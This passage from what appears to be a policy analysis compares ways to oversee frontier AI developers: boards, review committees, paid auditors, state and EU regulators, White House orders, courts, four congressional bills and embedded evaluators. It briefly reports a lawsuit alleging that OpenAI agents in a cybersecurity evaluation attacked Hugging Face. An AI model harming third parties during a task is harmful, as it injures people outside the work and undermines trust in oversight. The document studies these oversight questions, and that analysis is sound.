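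| US executive | High but scarce | From companies, though not from politics | Mostly what companies volunteer | Export controls | Days | Officials, by unpublished criteria |
| Courts | Borrowed from expert witnesses | Highest | Internal records and sworn testimony | Orders and damages | Often years | The judge |

### Developers and their boards

In 2025, METR listed twelve developers that had published safety policies for frontier models. A developer knows its model better than any outsider and can halt a training run in minutes, so it makes sense for it to assess the model first.

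But the manager who classifies a project may also have to launch the product on time. Companies can reduce this conflict through internal audit, in which a separate team checks the managers' work and reports to a committee of the board. In the example above, an internal auditor could compare the evaluation plan with the company's code, see that the model's work had gone into the training system, and tell the directors that the label was wrong.

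Directors may still find it hard to act. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The dispute was not clearly about safety, but it suggests that a board with full legal authority can lose a confrontation with employees and investors. Representative Sara Jacobs objected more broadly that "no industry gets to police itself" in her office's statement when she and two colleagues published the outline of the SAFE AI Act.

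### Review committees

A committee modelled on IRBs could decide whether an AI project was evaluation or internal use before it started, so that the person who benefits from the label would not choose it. HHS similarly advises American institutions not to let scientists decide that their own studies are exempt from review.

IRBs have made inconsistent decisions about the same study, which is a reason for caution. Green, Lowery and colleagues reported in 2006 on an observational study at 43 clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the same federal rule, one clinic's board exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. If each AI company had its own committee, the same test with internet access might need approval at one company and count as routine at another.

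Money can also influence a committee. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, invented a company and a surgical gel, then asked three review boards to approve tests of the gel on people. GAO reported in *Undercover Tests Show the Institutional Review Board System Is Vulnerable to Unethical Manipulation* that two boards rejected the plan, but Coast IRB, a commercial board, approved it. A commercial board is paid by the organisations whose research it reviews. A university's board has a different conflict of interest, because the university may lose a grant if the board rejects a study.

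One shared board for all frontier developers would be more consistent than a committee in each company, and developers could not shop around for a lenient one. The Common Rule now takes a similar approach, generally requiring a single IRB for federally funded studies at several American sites. A shared AI board would depend heavily on the plan it received. If engineers began using a model's code three weeks after approval, the board might not find out until they reported it.

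### Private auditors and who pays them

Auditors can examine what a company did as well as what it planned to do. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and groups including Consumer Reports asked Congress to make independent audits mandatory. They wanted more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

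Several recent bills would create independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess developers. One argument for using them instead of government testers is that the science is immature. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that the government cannot simply run the tests because they do not exist yet. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, prefers licensed verifiers to technical standards written into statute because capabilities and good practice keep changing.

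The developer normally pays its evaluator. Under a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a summary of Politico's story. That rule would prevent a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator would still want the client's business next year. This incentive is strong because the market is so small. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, only about five companies would fall into the top tier of the FRONTIER Act, the only tier that must hire a verifier, so a verifier that lost one of them would lose about a fifth of its possible clients.

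The draft also set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. In Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

There is good evidence from another industry that how auditors are paid matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some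 of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

An AI regulator could copy most of this by charging developers a fee and choosing the auditors itself. Repeating the measurements would be harder than it is for chimney emissions, because two competent teams may get different results from the same model if one spends more time on prompts and tools.

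Lawmakers also have to decide whether auditors should be liable for their mistakes. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act shielded verifiers from liability. This protection might attract firms that would otherwise fear a ruinous lawsuit after a catastrophe, but it would also remove one of their reasons to be careful.

An auditor's power over labels depends on what the law requires the auditor to check. Under the Illinois law, an auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework, which might define evaluation broadly. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would go further. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a verifier would have to assess whether the framework and the company's safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, and would have to be given access to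 unredacted records at any time. A verifier could therefore object to a definition that let six weeks of real work count as a test.

### State offices and the EU AI Office

The state laws on frontier AI give public officials information, but few ways to intervene before harm occurs. In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues write that California trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, while government bodies verify the disclosures. They conclude that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models and more information about serious incidents, and that it has to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

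Verification requires people who understand frontier models, and few people do. One contributor to the Carnegie report now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law. Another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, has joined OpenAI. These moves show that regulators recruit from the same small group as the companies they oversee, though they don't show that anybody acted improperly.

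A state office receives a company's summary only after the company has decided what to assess, and California's office cannot reclassify the work on its own. A judge could reject the company's label if the state's attorney general sued, but the penalty might not worry a large developer. If a court treated 30 days of mislabelled use as one violation, California could seek at most $1 million. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million a day, or $30 million for the same period.

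Federal law could also remove the states' role. The June draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own frontier safety laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to back a bill overriding state AI laws before he persuaded Representative Lori Trahan, according to LawAI. The three main federal bills of December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place.

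The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has greater formal powers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents from a provider, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and request access to the source code. It can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

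The Commission can reject a developer's claim that its work is scientific research, though the Court of Justice has the final say. But these powers apply to providers, and a company that uses a model only internally may deny that it is one. The AI Office might then need the company's records to prove that it is entitled to them. An order to withdraw a model from the market would also have little effect if the model had never been on the market, although an order to reduce its risks could still help.

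### The White House

The US executive branch can act faster than any legislature. In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which Roll Call describes as setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The administration followed it in August with a testing framework that it had not published by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI ...* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement de facto licensing and points out that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to the framework. It was also unclear whether a developer could share a model with foreign governments.

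The reviews are voluntary, but a company that declines one takes a risk. The June export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how quickly the government could take a model away from its users. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls the result ad hoc governance, in which the White House ultimately decides on releases through executive orders and export controls. The June order also showed that officials can restrict internal use without first deciding whether it is research.

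Secrecy makes this power hard to check. Developers cannot prepare for rules they have not seen, or tell whether officials treated them and their competitors equally. If officials accepted a company's label for an unreleased model, outsiders would not know why. Officials may have good reasons to keep test questions secret, since developers could train models to pass them and some questions might reveal military or cyber methods. But those reasons do not apply to the criteria for deciding which models need testing, so the government could publish the criteria.

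The government's main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Third Way considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small to assess models systematically. At that rate, CAISI would have $45 million over three years, while a company has to spend at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period to reach the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

Even mandatory testing depends on the evaluator's capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a developer's proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline for a model, its developer could release it anyway. If CAISI had enough staff to finish only two evaluations a month and five companies submitted models at once, three of those models could reach the public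 without a completed evaluation. The institute suggests that with only about five frontier companies, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry.

The White House has also asked companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

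The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, oversees the accord. It began work in October and told companies to report incidents, as Stan (2026) describes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In December it agreed dates with the six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

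These commitments are more concrete than the September accord, which had no dates, but they are still voluntary. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, long before anyone examines a model.

### Courts and liability

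Courts are better able than most regulators to determine whether a project's label is accurate, because lawyers can demand internal messages, question engineers under oath and call expert witnesses. In the six-week evaluation example, a message in which someone asked when the model's code would be ready to use could be stronger evidence than the title on the project plan.

California is testing this approach in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, so the case may show how much a research setting matters to a judge. If the main issue is whether the company could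 have foreseen and prevented the harm, its scientific purpose should matter little.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under a rule like this, Hugging Face might have to prove only what the agents did and the damage they caused, not that OpenAI was careless. Developers would pay for accidents during research as well as after release, which would give them a reason to contain their tests even when no inspector was watching.

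The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, as the backstop for other safety duties, but also considers it the hardest part of the system to define. Liability works badly for the largest risks. A company cannot compensate people who have died, and may not be able to pay for a disaster that damages a whole country. A near miss may leave nobody with a claim, and a victim may never learn which model was responsible. Courts can deter such harm, but they usually act after it has happened.

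### Four proposals for Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it, according to Hashim and colleagues. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The leaked Anthropic draft gives the government a much weaker role.

| Proposal | Who checks the models | When | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
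| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Before internal use or release | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before release | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Continuously | The Commerce Secretary, for limited periods |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Private evaluators that certify themselves | Periodically | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |

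The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The process would at least be easier to challenge under a published law than under a secret framework. But the bill would require approval only for release, so a company might use a model internally for months before it had to apply.

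The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers any company that has started training a model with more than 10^26 operations. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court.

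Because an order can cover development, internal use and deployment, a company could not escape it by relabeling its activity. But the Secretary could act only against a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. A company using a model without a proper assessment would usually face fines, not an emergency order.

The verifier's ordinary standard is also vague. Under the July version, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. One verifier might give more weight to new medicines and another to the chance of a biological attack, so they could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, much as the veterans' clinics did about the same study. The Under Secretary who licenses the verifiers could reduce such disagreement by issuing rules, and GAO would have to report every year on whether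 the verifiers were independent of the industry.

Anthropic's draft reverses the order of events in an emergency by requiring Commerce to persuade a federal court first. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. According to Hashim, the judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

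A reasonable argument for involving a court early is that an official with unlimited discretion could use an order like the one against Fable 5 to punish a company for its politics. But the FRONTIER Act also protects against this by limiting each order and allowing a prompt hearing, and it does not leave a dangerous model running while lawyers prepare their case.

Critics also saw the draft as a company's attempt to write its own rules. The draft would have prevented the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and it would have overridden state laws on frontier AI. Hashim acknowledges that it improved on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including company security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise part of the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI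 safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic's published framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had already called for independent evaluators and for narrow limits on state laws.

The SAFE AI Act gives officials the most power. The government would test models before internal use and set the safety standards. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

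That power would reach into research itself, so the concern about overreach is serious. A limit on "the rate of growth in capabilities" needs a reliable measure of capability, which nobody has, and an official who misjudged capability could delay useful discoveries. Testing before internal use could also be expensive if each small change to a model required a new test. But the bill could also act too slowly. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, and internal models may have gone through several generations by then.

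### Evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be government employees. Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and says Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. Schiff, whose own bill relies on outside organisations, had also praised the idea and, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and a law requiring every company to accept them.

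An embedded evaluator is well placed to notice when research turns into use. In the six-week example, the evaluator could see the model's code enter the training system the day it happened. An annual auditor might find out months later, and a state office might never find out. But if the arrangement is voluntary, the company can limit the evaluator's access or end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

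People who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to share their assumptions. American bank regulators have long placed examiners inside the largest banks. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and he found that its examiners were often too deferential to the banks they supervised. Regulators could rotate AI evaluators between companies, have an agency pay them, and bar them for a time from working for a company they had inspected. Barring them would make recruitment harder, since the companies can pay far more than the government.

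The direct cost would be modest for the industry but large for CAISI. If each evaluator cost $400,000 a year including overheads, placing ten in each of five companies would cost $20 million a year, more than CAISI's current budget. A fee on the companies could cover this, provided that the agency collected the money and the companies had no say in whom it hired. Each evaluator could also leak secrets or steal weights, so the companies would need to log evaluators' access as they do for their own staff.

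Embedded evaluators should be able to correct a label. To do so, they would have to establish which model did the work, what it could access and where its output went, but they would not need to judge whether the project is good science. This power is much narrower than the one that worried the Ninth Circuit in the encryption case, where officials could decide who was allowed to publish research.

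A developer could propose the label and start low-risk work at once. If the evaluator disagreed, the stricter duties would apply until the agency decided, normally within a few days, and the developer could then appeal to a court. The agency would need the power to order a pause, since an evaluator who can only write a report may be unable to stop the work. In the example, the engineers would stop adding the model's code to the training system while the agency decided, but they could continue isolated tests.
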